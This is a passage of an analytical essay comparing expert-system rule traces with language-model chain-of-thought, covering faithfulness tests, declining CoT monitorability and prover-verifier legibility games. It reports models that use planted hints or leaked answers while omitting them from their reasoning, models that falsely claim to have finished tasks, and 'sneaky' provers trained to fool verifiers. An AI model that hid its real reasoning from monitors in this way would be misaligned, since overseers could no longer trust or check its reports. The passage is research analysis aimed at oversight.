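The MYCIN group had reasons for using rules that had little to do with explanation. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's collected papers, compares MYCIN with DENDRAL, an earlier program for analysing chemical data that kept much of its knowledge in LISP procedures. The group wanted to see whether MYCIN could use only rules in a field as complex as medicine. They also expected rules to be easier to change. They might well have chosen rules even if MYCIN hadn't had to explain itself, so if rules made it perform worse, we can't attribute all of the loss to explanation.

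The chapter concludes that simple rules were sufficient for expert-level performance, but it doesn't claim that they were necessary or the best design. It also describes a trade-off between simplicity and expressive power. Frames, an alternative to rules, describe a concept through its labelled links to other concepts. They can distinguish a part from a subtype, for example, which MYCIN's rules could not, but the extra detail may complicate the routines that produce explanations.

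Some tasks did not fit the rule format. Choosing a combination of drugs meant satisfying several constraints at once, and two later programs, ONCOCIN and a patient-monitoring program called VM, needed tight control over the order of their steps. In these cases the group gave up the standard framework. The record may therefore make rules look more capable than they were, because the programs that kept to them mostly did work that suited rules, such as picking likely causes from MYCIN's fixed list of 120 organisms.

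Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's drug selection, a part of the program that the group had rewritten partly to make it explainable. Clancey (1977) describes in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* how programmers had patched the original code for one special case after another until they could no longer predict the effects of a change. The logic had also become too confusing to explain easily, so they started again.

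The new version worked in three steps:

1. It ranked the drugs for each organism as first, second or third choices, using rules about such matters as resistance.
2. It proposed combinations in a fixed order: one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then a first and a second choice, and so on.
3. It rejected any combination that left a likely organism untreated, used two drugs of the same class, or was unsafe for the patient. The first combination to pass became the advice.

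MYCIN recorded why it kept or dropped each drug. A doctor could also type in a different prescription and see how it compared with MYCIN's. For example, if the doctor's drugs were a first and a third choice, MYCIN would rank them below its own first and second choices.

The group gave up some methods so that the program could explain itself. They decided against Bayesian analysis and other mathematical scoring because they wanted the program's judgments to look familiar to physicians. Clancey nevertheless reports acceptable recommendations for a library of more than 100 meningitis patients, and concludes that a cleanly structured program can provide both good performance and simple explanations. He gives no scores for the old code, so we can't tell whether the advice improved. It plausibly did, since code that programmers can't follow is hard to correct.

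### Would deeper explanations have helped?

Clancey observed in 1983 that MYCIN had solved problems well even though it contained no knowledge of strategy or of the reasons for its rules, so a program can evidently apply rules successfully without containing the reasons they are right.

That knowledge would have helped with unfamiliar cases. People normally caught meningitis from the fungus *Coccidioides* by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. When people in the San Francisco Bay Area caught it without making the trip, their cases seemed to break all the rules. Unusual southeasterly winds had carried the fungus to them. A physician who understood how the disease spread could make sense of this, but MYCIN could not. In such cases, a program that gave deeper explanations could also be more capable, which would make the tax negative.

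Clancey expected the reverse for ordinary cases. A student who always works through the causal story solves problems inefficiently, while an expert's compiled knowledge leads more directly from the evidence to the likely diagnosis. The slowdown caused by NEOMYCIN's abandoned interpreter is a rare hint from the period that explanation required extra computation, but one failed attempt can't show how much explanation slows systems in general.

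### A program that could not explain itself

INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was a well-known medical program without an explanation facility. It covered much of internal medicine rather than specialising in infections. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) reported in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that its knowledge base included over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and took 15 person-years of work.

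The program scored each disease by adding and subtracting points. Suppose a patient has three findings listed for alcoholic hepatitis. Characteristic deposits in the liver cells are worth 20 points, a long history of alcoholism 10, and fever, which is common in many diseases, only 1. If a biopsy doesn't show the inflammation expected in nearly every case, the program subtracts 30, leaving a score of 1. It also subtracted points for findings that the disease wouldn't explain.

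On 19 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, INTERNIST-1 did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who discussed the cases in the journal. Its developers judged it too unreliable for clinical use. The faults they listed for correction included that it could not explain its reasoning and that it sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause.

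This doesn't show that explaining its reasoning made MYCIN perform better, because MYCIN was choosing drugs for one kind of infection, while INTERNIST-1 was looking for any combination of several hundred diseases. INTERNIST-1 was also not inherently opaque, since its builders could have printed the points behind each score, much as I just did for hepatitis. A doctor might still have wanted to know where the points came from.

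A proper comparison would have given two teams the same experts, budget and cases, and required only one team to make its program explain itself. I know of no such experiment from the period.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues by contradiction that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that human-readable rules cannot capture. Cheng takes a full explanation of a model to be a set of such rules that describes its behaviour on every input. That set would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models, so no such set can describe everything a language model does.

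This sets a very high standard for explanation. A doctor who typed WHY wanted to know why MYCIN was asking a particular question, and didn't need to predict everything the system would do. Someone may be able to explain faithfully why a language model gave a particular answer even if nobody can write out its complete behaviour.

The argument also uses "expert system" in two senses. To equate readable rules with an expert system, Cheng has to count every program that anyone could write in such rules. But the historical evidence covers only the programs that people actually built, mostly by interviewing experts. The failure of those programs shows the limits of what their builders managed to write. The same reasoning in 1980 would have implied that no computer could ever beat the world chess champion, because no program had yet done so.

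Cheng replies that the failure was one of principle, because if-then rules can't capture quantities that continuously depend on each other, however many rules one writes. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox with perfect skill in a story from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, and so on.

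That can't be the obstacle for a language model, which runs on a digital computer. The computer performs discrete operations on numbers of limited precision, so someone could in principle write out those operations as a gigantic list of if-then rules. The list would reproduce the model exactly, but it would be too long for anyone to read and understand. Cheng rejects this kind of practical limit as the explanation.

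The story fits the interviews better, because a builder who relies on experts' descriptions will miss any part of the skill that experts can't describe. But a program that learns its rules from data doesn't depend on anyone's ability to describe a skill.

The claim that expert systems are "strictly weaker" is true of the range of tasks they can do, since no expert system could hold a general conversation or write an essay. Showing that language models are also better at every narrow task would require a direct test, and Cheng doesn't cite one. This is a minor flaw, because Cheng's argument depends only on the difference in range.

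A more serious problem is that the argument doesn't justify the word "precisely". If readable rules can't cover everything a model does, it doesn't follow that the part they miss contains all of the model's valuable abilities. That part could just as well contain its strange mistakes.

Cheng also considers whether language models could do the explaining. Cheng argues that a model can't fully explain itself, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and that a larger model used to explain it would itself need explaining. But Gödel's theorem concerns what certain formal systems can prove. It doesn't stop a program from containing a complete description of itself, and even a short program can print its own code. We can also check an explanation without understanding whoever wrote it, just as a teacher can mark a proof without knowing how the student thought of it.

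### What the complexity-gap theorem proves

A mathematical result gives Cheng's intuition a more solid basis. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's complexity-gap theorem is that if

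K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

Suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then the short program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could be no longer than the one for g. This contradicts the assumption.

For example, suppose a program withholds tetracycline from children under eight unless the infection is life-threatening and no other drug will work. The explanation "It never gives tetracycline to children under eight" is simpler but wrong about the exceptions. Any simplification of a system with no redundancy must similarly get some cases wrong.

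However, the theorem guarantees only that the explanation fails on at least one input. It could fail for one patient in a million or for half of them. Rao shows that for a random yes-or-no function, a much simpler explanation will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But useful models pick up regularities in the world, so they are far from random. We also cannot calculate where a particular model falls between these extremes, because there is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity.

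A short program can also be harder to read than a much longer set of plain rules. And Rao's definition requires only that g approximate f's outputs. An explanation could meet that standard perfectly and still be unfaithful, because it could match every output while describing a method the system never used.

Rao also argues that an explanation of a model's behaviour around one input can be far simpler than an explanation of all its behaviour. This is clearly right for a small enough neighbourhood, where a smooth function barely changes and a single number approximates it well. Rao extends the result to larger neighbourhoods, but the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store the different values there, so I don't think the extension holds in general. Even in a small neighbourhood, the explanation may be less useful than a user would hope. "Patients very similar to this one also get a risk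 score of about 0.3" is accurate, but it hardly explains why the model gives them that score.

A simple program can disagree with a model without being less accurate, which is the most important point for the capability tax. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a simple set of rules disagrees with it on 10% of them. The rules score 70% if the model was right in every disagreement and 90% if it was wrong in every one. The theorem's limit on how well a simple program can imitate a complex one is therefore not a limit on how well the simple program can do the job.

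### Readable models that match opaque ones

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often wrongly assume a model must give up accuracy to be readable. She held that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure. She therefore recommended using a readable model for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain an opaque one afterwards.

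The claim concerned tables of data, where the evidence is fairly encouraging. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite two methods, Bayesian Rule Lists and CORELS, that learn short lists of rules from data and can remain competitive with opaque models. They also think that readable models often struggle when many factors interact in complicated ways, and they test whether a language model can write rules that avoid this weakness.

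Their system first collects two kinds of evidence. One component summarises the training data and looks for measurements that help predict the outcome. Another prompts a language model for medical knowledge about each measurement, including sensible thresholds. The language model then writes a program in Python, an ordinary programming language. The program might check, for example, whether the patient is at least 65 and has a systolic blood pressure below 90. The system runs the program, shows the language model the program's errors, and has the model make small edits. It keeps every valid version, so a reviewer can see how the rules changed.

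The finished program either sends each patient down a series of yes-or-no branches or, much as INTERNIST-1 did, adds up points for the conditions the patient meets. In both cases, a reviewer reads the same code that makes the prediction. The language model that wrote the code remains opaque, but it is not used to make the prediction.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on several medical datasets, including UK Biobank and the hospital database MIMIC, and report that it predicted about as well as the best existing methods. The rules did especially well when there were few patients to learn from or when the outcome was rare. They also adapted well when the available measurements changed in a simulation, because the language model could revise the old rules instead of starting again. The method may still have been slightly less accurate on some datasets, but the results don't show the large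 loss of accuracy that Cheng's argument would lead us to expect.

The method also changes how much work it takes to build such a system. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls acquiring knowledge the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems, and the group's attempts to manage without specialist programmers had largely failed. Now a language model can write the rules and test them against thousands of patients. If expert systems fell behind mainly because people had to write them by hand, we can learn little from their record about how well readable rules can perform today.

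These rules can still have the same fault as MYCIN's. A reviewer can see that the program uses a threshold of 65 without learning whether the number reflects biology, a medical convention or an accident of the training data. Predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a table of measurements is also the kind of task that already suited rules. Nobody has yet produced a readable set of rules that can write an essay or hold a conversation as well as a language model, so Cheng's conclusion could still be right for those abilities, even though the argument for it fails.

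## Is a language model's written reasoning a record of how it reached its answer?

MYCIN's rule trace was accurate because the program ran the same rules that it printed. No comparable mechanism ensures that a language model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. The text may contain steps the model needed to reach the answer, or it may accompany an answer the model would have given anyway. Researchers have several ways to tell these cases apart, and their results depend heavily on how hard the problem is for the model.

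### Why writing adds computing power

Some calculations have to be done in order. In the following puzzle, the last digit of the running total determines which number to add next.

| Last digit of the total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number to add | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

In the following calculation, the last digit of each number determines how much to add next. The first number is 4, which means adding 8 to get 12. The last digit is now 2, which means adding 9 to get 21. Four more additions give 27, 35, 39 and 46. Nobody following these steps can begin the fourth addition before finishing the third, because the amount to add depends on the third result.

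A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can do in one run. Suppose a model has enough layers for three of these additions. If it has to give the sixth total immediately, it gets only as far as 27 and must guess the rest. If it writes each total down, it can read "27" as input on a later run and use all its layers for the next addition. As long as it keeps writing, it can do hundreds of additions this way.

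Adding an ordinary list of numbers is easier because a model can add several pairs at the same time. With eight numbers, it can add four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. That takes three rounds, and sixty-four numbers take only six, so a long problem can require little written reasoning.

Even the puzzle has a shortcut. After ten additions the last digit is 4 again and the total has risen by 60, so the pattern repeats. A model that found this cycle could use one multiplication to work out that the total after 600 additions is 3,604, without writing out any of the additions. How much a model has to write therefore depends on which shortcuts it has learnt as well as on the problem.

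Extra text can also improve a model's answers without recording how it reached them. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, refers to an earlier finding that recent models did better at maths when the prompt contained filler tokens or repeated the problem. Filler probably helps by giving the model more positions at which to work in parallel, but it can't carry an intermediate total from one run to the next, as the written "27" did.

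### Does the model mention a planted hint?

In the best-known test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. It used six kinds of hint. One was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another put the answer in what looked like the code for grading the test. The researchers looked only at cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, and adjusted for switches expected by chance. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on a set of graduate-level science questions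 than on an easier set.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by following hints to wrong answers. It learnt to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most settings its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Earlier models had the same fault. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

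The 25% figure measures how often Claude's written reasoning mentioned a known influence, in cases where that influence changed the answer. It doesn't measure how much of the reasoning was false. A chain of thought could omit the professor and still report accurately how the model had ruled out options B and C.

These hints were also simple enough that a model could adopt the professor's answer in a single run, without using the text as memory. METR based its reply later in 2025 on this point. It ran a similar test but made some clues too complicated to use without calculation. When the model couldn't exploit a clue without writing, it almost always wrote the calculation down. Even when a model didn't acknowledge a simpler clue, another model could usually detect its use from the text.

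The two studies are compatible. Anthropic showed that a chain of thought often leaves out an influence the model can act on without writing out any steps, and METR showed that it rarely leaves out a calculation the model has to write down. Which result matters more depends on the risk in question. A complicated plan to cheat on a task probably needs writing out, so METR's result is reassuring there. But a model can mark down loan applicants because of their postcode without writing out any steps, so its chain of thought could discuss income and debts at length without mentioning the postcode.

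### Editing or cutting short the reasoning

Researchers can also change the text and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model working on the puzzle has written the totals up to 27, and an experimenter stops it there and asks for the sixth total. If it still answers 46, it didn't need to write the remaining steps.

The experimenter could instead change the 27 to 28 and let the model continue. A model that relied on the written total would add 5, 7 and 4 to it and answer 44. A model that had worked out the answer independently would still answer 43, but so would one that noticed the error and corrected it, which would be good reasoning. An unchanged answer is therefore ambiguous, while an answer of exactly 44 is strong evidence that the model used the written total.

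Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used both methods in 2023. Cutting the reasoning short often changed the answers to algebra word problems but rarely changed the answers to easy science questions. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did. These models are now obsolete, and developers had not trained them to reason at length, as they do with models now. But the larger models probably depended less on written reasoning because a more capable model can answer more questions without it, and that is still true.

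These experiments show whether the text affects the answer, but not whether the words mean what they appear to mean. A model could use "27" to stand for some other quantity, and its answer would still change when someone edited the number.

### Predicting behaviour from the reasoning

Recent tests measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose three types of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes how six of their evaluations work. In each one, a separate model acts as the monitor, reading the chain of thought and some background on the task but not the final answer.

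- **Intervention tests** ask whether the monitor can detect an outside influence. The researchers might add a hint about the answer, a suggestion that encourages a wrong moral judgement, or remembered information about the user that could affect the advice.
- **Process tests** ask whether the text reveals the steps a task needs. In one of them, the monitor has to identify which theorems the model applied.
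- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict a feature of the answer. For example, when the model lacks information that it needs, will it admit this or misleadingly claim to have finished?

An intervention test with hints resembles Anthropic's experiment, but it gives the monitor credit for inferring from the text that the model used the hint, even if the model doesn't say so.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors did better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions. Leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were typically more monitorable, which fits METR's finding, since a longer text usually contains more of the model's work. However, longer reasoning also takes more computing.

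A monitor's good score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. The monitor may have learnt that a hesitant style tends to come before a false claim of success, and predict the claim correctly without learning anything about how the model decided to make it. These predictions could also fail on the next model, which may write differently.

### Harder problems without written steps

METR's argument depends on the model being unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning, so researchers have begun to measure how hard a problem must be before a model needs to do so. They make the model answer immediately, with no chain of thought, and estimate how long a person would need to solve each problem. The model's "time horizon" is the human solving time at which it succeeds on half the problems.

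In December 2025 Greenblatt put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on maths problems, and found that it had been doubling every nine months. Greenblatt estimated the human times by having Opus 4.5 judge how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American maths competition for school students. If the horizon kept doubling every nine months, it would have reached about nine minutes a year later.

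Later tests found a much larger jump. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures for maths. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No previously tested model had managed problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

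AISI and Greenblatt had different students in mind, so 40 minutes isn't directly comparable with 3.5, but within AISI's own tests the increase was more than sixfold. The 40 minutes is how long the student would need to solve the problem, not how long the model computes. The model may not go through 40 minutes' worth of human steps, since it may know shortcuts that the student doesn't, like the cycle in the puzzle. The figure also comes from maths, and a model might need to write much more when planning a business trip or looking for a fault in a program.

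Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models are better at reasoning without a chain of thought when the underlying base model has lower perplexity (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). A base model is the product of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have 1.

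The connection makes sense because a model can't write notes during pretraining. If a document gives a problem and its answer without any working, the model can predict the answer only by remembering it or by working it out internally. Training that improves these predictions should therefore also improve unwritten calculation. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that prediction and unwritten calculation are strongly correlated. The correlation alone wouldn't show that one improves the other, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

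Perplexity has recently been falling much faster. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's measurements of how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predicted the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the measurements for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. Developers want this progress because better prediction makes models more capable in general. Making the written reasoning less necessary appears to be an unintended side effect.

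Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers more than once before producing a token. In the puzzle, a model whose layers can do three additions could do six by going through them twice, and wouldn't need to write down 27.

A model that can answer without writing out its steps may still write them out in full. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, however, has become less informative. OpenAI's documentation, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than its predecessor GPT 5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so the decrease can't be due only to Astra writing less.

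AISI's measurements support the same conclusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability might be fragile, but they were mostly describing a risk then.

Wang and colleagues treat unwritten reasoning as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. Their other proxy is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what to put in its chain of thought. Controllability rose with reinforcement learning and with training on model-written text. It is uncertain how well controllability stands in for monitorability, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between the two varied with the instruction and the test.

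### A chain of thought compared with a rule trace

| | Rule trace | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | The program applied these rules, and they had this content | The model took in this text before producing its answer |
| What is missing | Why the rules are right, and anything the program did outside its rules | Any work done between tokens, and influences that the text doesn't mention |
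| What happens as the system improves | The trace stays accurate for each new rule | The model can do more of the work without writing |

A chain of thought comes with a much weaker guarantee than a rule trace. A rule trace would pass an editing test by construction, but editing a model's chain of thought may or may not change the answer, and the only way to find out is to try it.

The rule trace also had large gaps, but they were in known places. Anyone who had studied MYCIN knew that the trace didn't cover the choice of drugs for any patient. The gaps in a chain of thought can differ from one question to the next. A model may write out the decisive calculation for one patient and leave out the decisive influence for another, and the two texts may look equally thorough.

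A chain of thought can, however, easily include the justification for a rule, which Clancey found missing from MYCIN. A language model advising against tetracycline for a small child can also explain that the drug binds to growing teeth. This helps a student understand the rule far better than a trace would. But the model may have learnt the rule and its justification from different texts, and given the advice without using the justification. A doctor can still check the advice by looking up the chemistry, but a developer can't safely infer from the explanation whether the model will weigh discoloured teeth against a fatal infection.

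Similarly, the physicians who advised Clancey's group often couldn't justify the rules they followed. As language models improve, they may also shift from working through the steps to producing the result directly. If so, part of what makes a model more capable also makes its written reasoning a less complete record of how it reached its answer, even if nobody intends it.

MYCIN's traces stayed faithful as the program gained rules, and its programmers knew when a change required new explanation routines. A language model's written reasoning can become a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer after an ordinary improvement in pretraining, though it may still read just as well.

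*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore sets out five conditions, in order, that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes an indicator for each. When several indicators show a problem, monitoring first failed at the earliest unmet condition. MYCIN's record reliably matched its reasoning, but a language model's may not, so developers have to test for this again with each new model.

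## How much accuracy is lost when solutions must be easy to check?

A chain of thought that misreports how a model reached its answer can still contain a sound argument for that answer. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right needs an argument they can check, whether or not the model used it. But training a model only to get right answers may not produce such arguments. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model this way on grade-school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. The researchers then trained a model to keep its solutions checkable and found that it was less accurate, a loss they called a "legibility tax".

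### How a prover-verifier game works

The training method adapts a game that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The verifier stands in for a human reader who is less capable than the prover but can follow a clear argument.

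The game aims at two properties. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a prover that is trying to fool it. To train for soundness, the researchers have the prover play two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", and its prompt tells it which one to play. Each round has three steps:

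1. The researchers collect solutions to problems with known answers, half of them right and half wrong, and train the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

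A trick that fools the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but gave 5 × 9 as 36. By round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5, or 15, and that her father is 5 × 15, or 75. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader must reread the question to find the mistake.

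The reward formula helps explain where accuracy might be lost. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier's scores average 3. The scores in this table are invented, but the rewards follow Kirchner and colleagues' formula.

| Solution | Answer | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| B | Wrong | 4 | −1 | 1 |
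| C | Right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | Wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 |

If a solution scores above average, its reward is the amount by which it beats the average when it suits the prover's role, and minus that amount when it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. Solution C has the right answer, but the helpful prover gets no more reward for it than for D, which has the wrong answer. Training on correctness alone would have given C full reward. The game therefore steers the model away from methods that work but that the verifier can't follow.

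The verifier's size matters too. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it became unstable with a ten-thousandth. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeatedly introduced "useful notations" before concluding that he had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

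### The tax in grade-school maths

The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution, rather than its final answer, was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less heavily optimised ones. They judged the solutions the helpful prover wrote after the game about as well as those of the original model, which had learnt from human-written maths.

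Training with the game produced a much less accurate model than training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts Kirchner and colleagues' results at about 60% for the model trained with the game and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, so the first model made about twice as many errors. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from correctness training. Together, these figures imply that the model started at about 40%.

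The game raised accuracy by 20 points from that starting point without making the solutions harder to check, but left it 20 points below that of the model trained for correctness. Neither comparison shows whether the game was the best way to get checkable solutions. Another option was to train for correctness and stop early, while the solutions were still readable. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. If a model stopped early had reached 60% accuracy with equally legible solutions, the game would have had no advantage.

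Some of the 20-point loss may also have come from the design of the game rather than from the need for legibility. One model played both roles, so training it to give wrong answers in one role could have made it less accurate in the other. The helpful prover did become less accurate towards the end of each round, and the researchers thought the shared model might be the reason.

Length may explain part of the contractors' difficulty, since a solution that works through a problem three times is hard to check in 45 seconds even if every line is clear. Kirchner and colleagues also report that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, but this was in a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. The stronger result is that training against a small model made solutions easier for people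 to check, which surprised the researchers and was the main reason for using a small model.

These results come from one set of easy problems with known answers. Current models solve nearly all such problems, so a 20-point loss on them is unlikely to recur. The loss could be larger on harder problems, because they leave more room for useful methods that a weak reader can't follow, but we can't estimate its size from this experiment.

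### Leaving the solver alone

Kirchner and colleagues thought their figure for lost accuracy might be too pessimistic, because the model's working also had to serve as its proof for the reader. Having a second model rewrite the working for the reader might keep solutions legible with little or no loss of accuracy.

Kim and Lee built this arrangement by training a solver purely for correctness, then leaving it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. They trained the translator with a game much like the original one. In its ordinary role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince a verifier. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the verifier was smaller still. Kim and Lee tested the results on 1,024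 grade-school maths problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Accuracy in the ordinary game was 34.7 points lower than the solver's. With the translator, it was 0.1 points lower, a difference of about one problem in the whole test.

But the comparison probably makes the translator look better than it is. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the improvement from correctness training, whereas OpenAI's had kept half. Kim and Lee stopped their game in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their prover also had to write its proof without working on the problem first, while the translator could draw on everything the solver had written. They suggest that this difference may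 have been another main cause of the lost accuracy. A fairer test would give the ordinary prover a scratchpad, although its proof would then also be a rewrite of earlier work.

The 56.9% is also less impressive than it looks because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with that answer. A program that copied the answer and wrote nothing else would keep all of the solver's accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, which is what matters, but they report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured during training.

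### Is the translation faithful?

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the solver, and 99.8% of their translations met this standard. This standard is much weaker than the usual one, which requires the translation to report the steps the solver used. Their prompt called for the solver's exact reasoning, but the reward depended only on the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, added 42 and 126, and answered 168. Before training, the translator kept both calculations. After eight rounds, it gave 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final version contained the same two steps but answered 126. The two texts therefore gave essentially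 the same working for different answers, and both left out the addition that would have shown which was right. Most readers can add 42 and 126 themselves, but a similarly important step in a harder problem might be more difficult to fill in.

A translator of this kind produces a reconstructive explanation, much as Wick and Thompson's second program did for expert systems. It stays closer to the original than a program that saw only the symptoms and the conclusion, because it reads all of the solver's text. But the reward doesn't require it to match anything in that text except the answer. Suppose the solver had written that 3 × 42 is 136 and still answered 168. A translator that corrected this to 126 would produce better maths but a less faithful account, and the reader wouldn't learn that the solver had made a mistake. Researchers could test for this by planting errors in the solver's working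 and counting how many remain in the translation.

Similarly, if the solver had found 168 in a leaked answer key, the translator could still write a valid derivation, which would mislead a developer checking whether the model cheats.

The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems. A good translator would make the solver's mistakes easy to see, but the reward only weakly encourages this. The translator wrote four versions of each solution. When the solver's answer was wrong, a version that kept the answer and was more convincing than average lost at most about 1.7 points, while a less convincing version lost 2. The best-rewarded version was therefore slightly more convincing than average. Only experiments with human readers can show whether such translations hide errors in practice.

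Kirchner and colleagues say they treat legibility as a way to check a solution while ignoring how the model reasoned, and they think correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. For checking solutions, translation may remove almost all of the accuracy loss, though running a second model takes extra computing. But Kim and Lee's figure of 0.1 points doesn't measure the accuracy lost when the goal is to find out how the solver works, because their translator didn't have to be faithful.

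### Checked by a machine, but hard to read

In mathematics, a verifier can be much stricter than a small language model. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so persuasive writing doesn't help a wrong proof pass. But a proof that passes may still be unreadable, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 illustrates.

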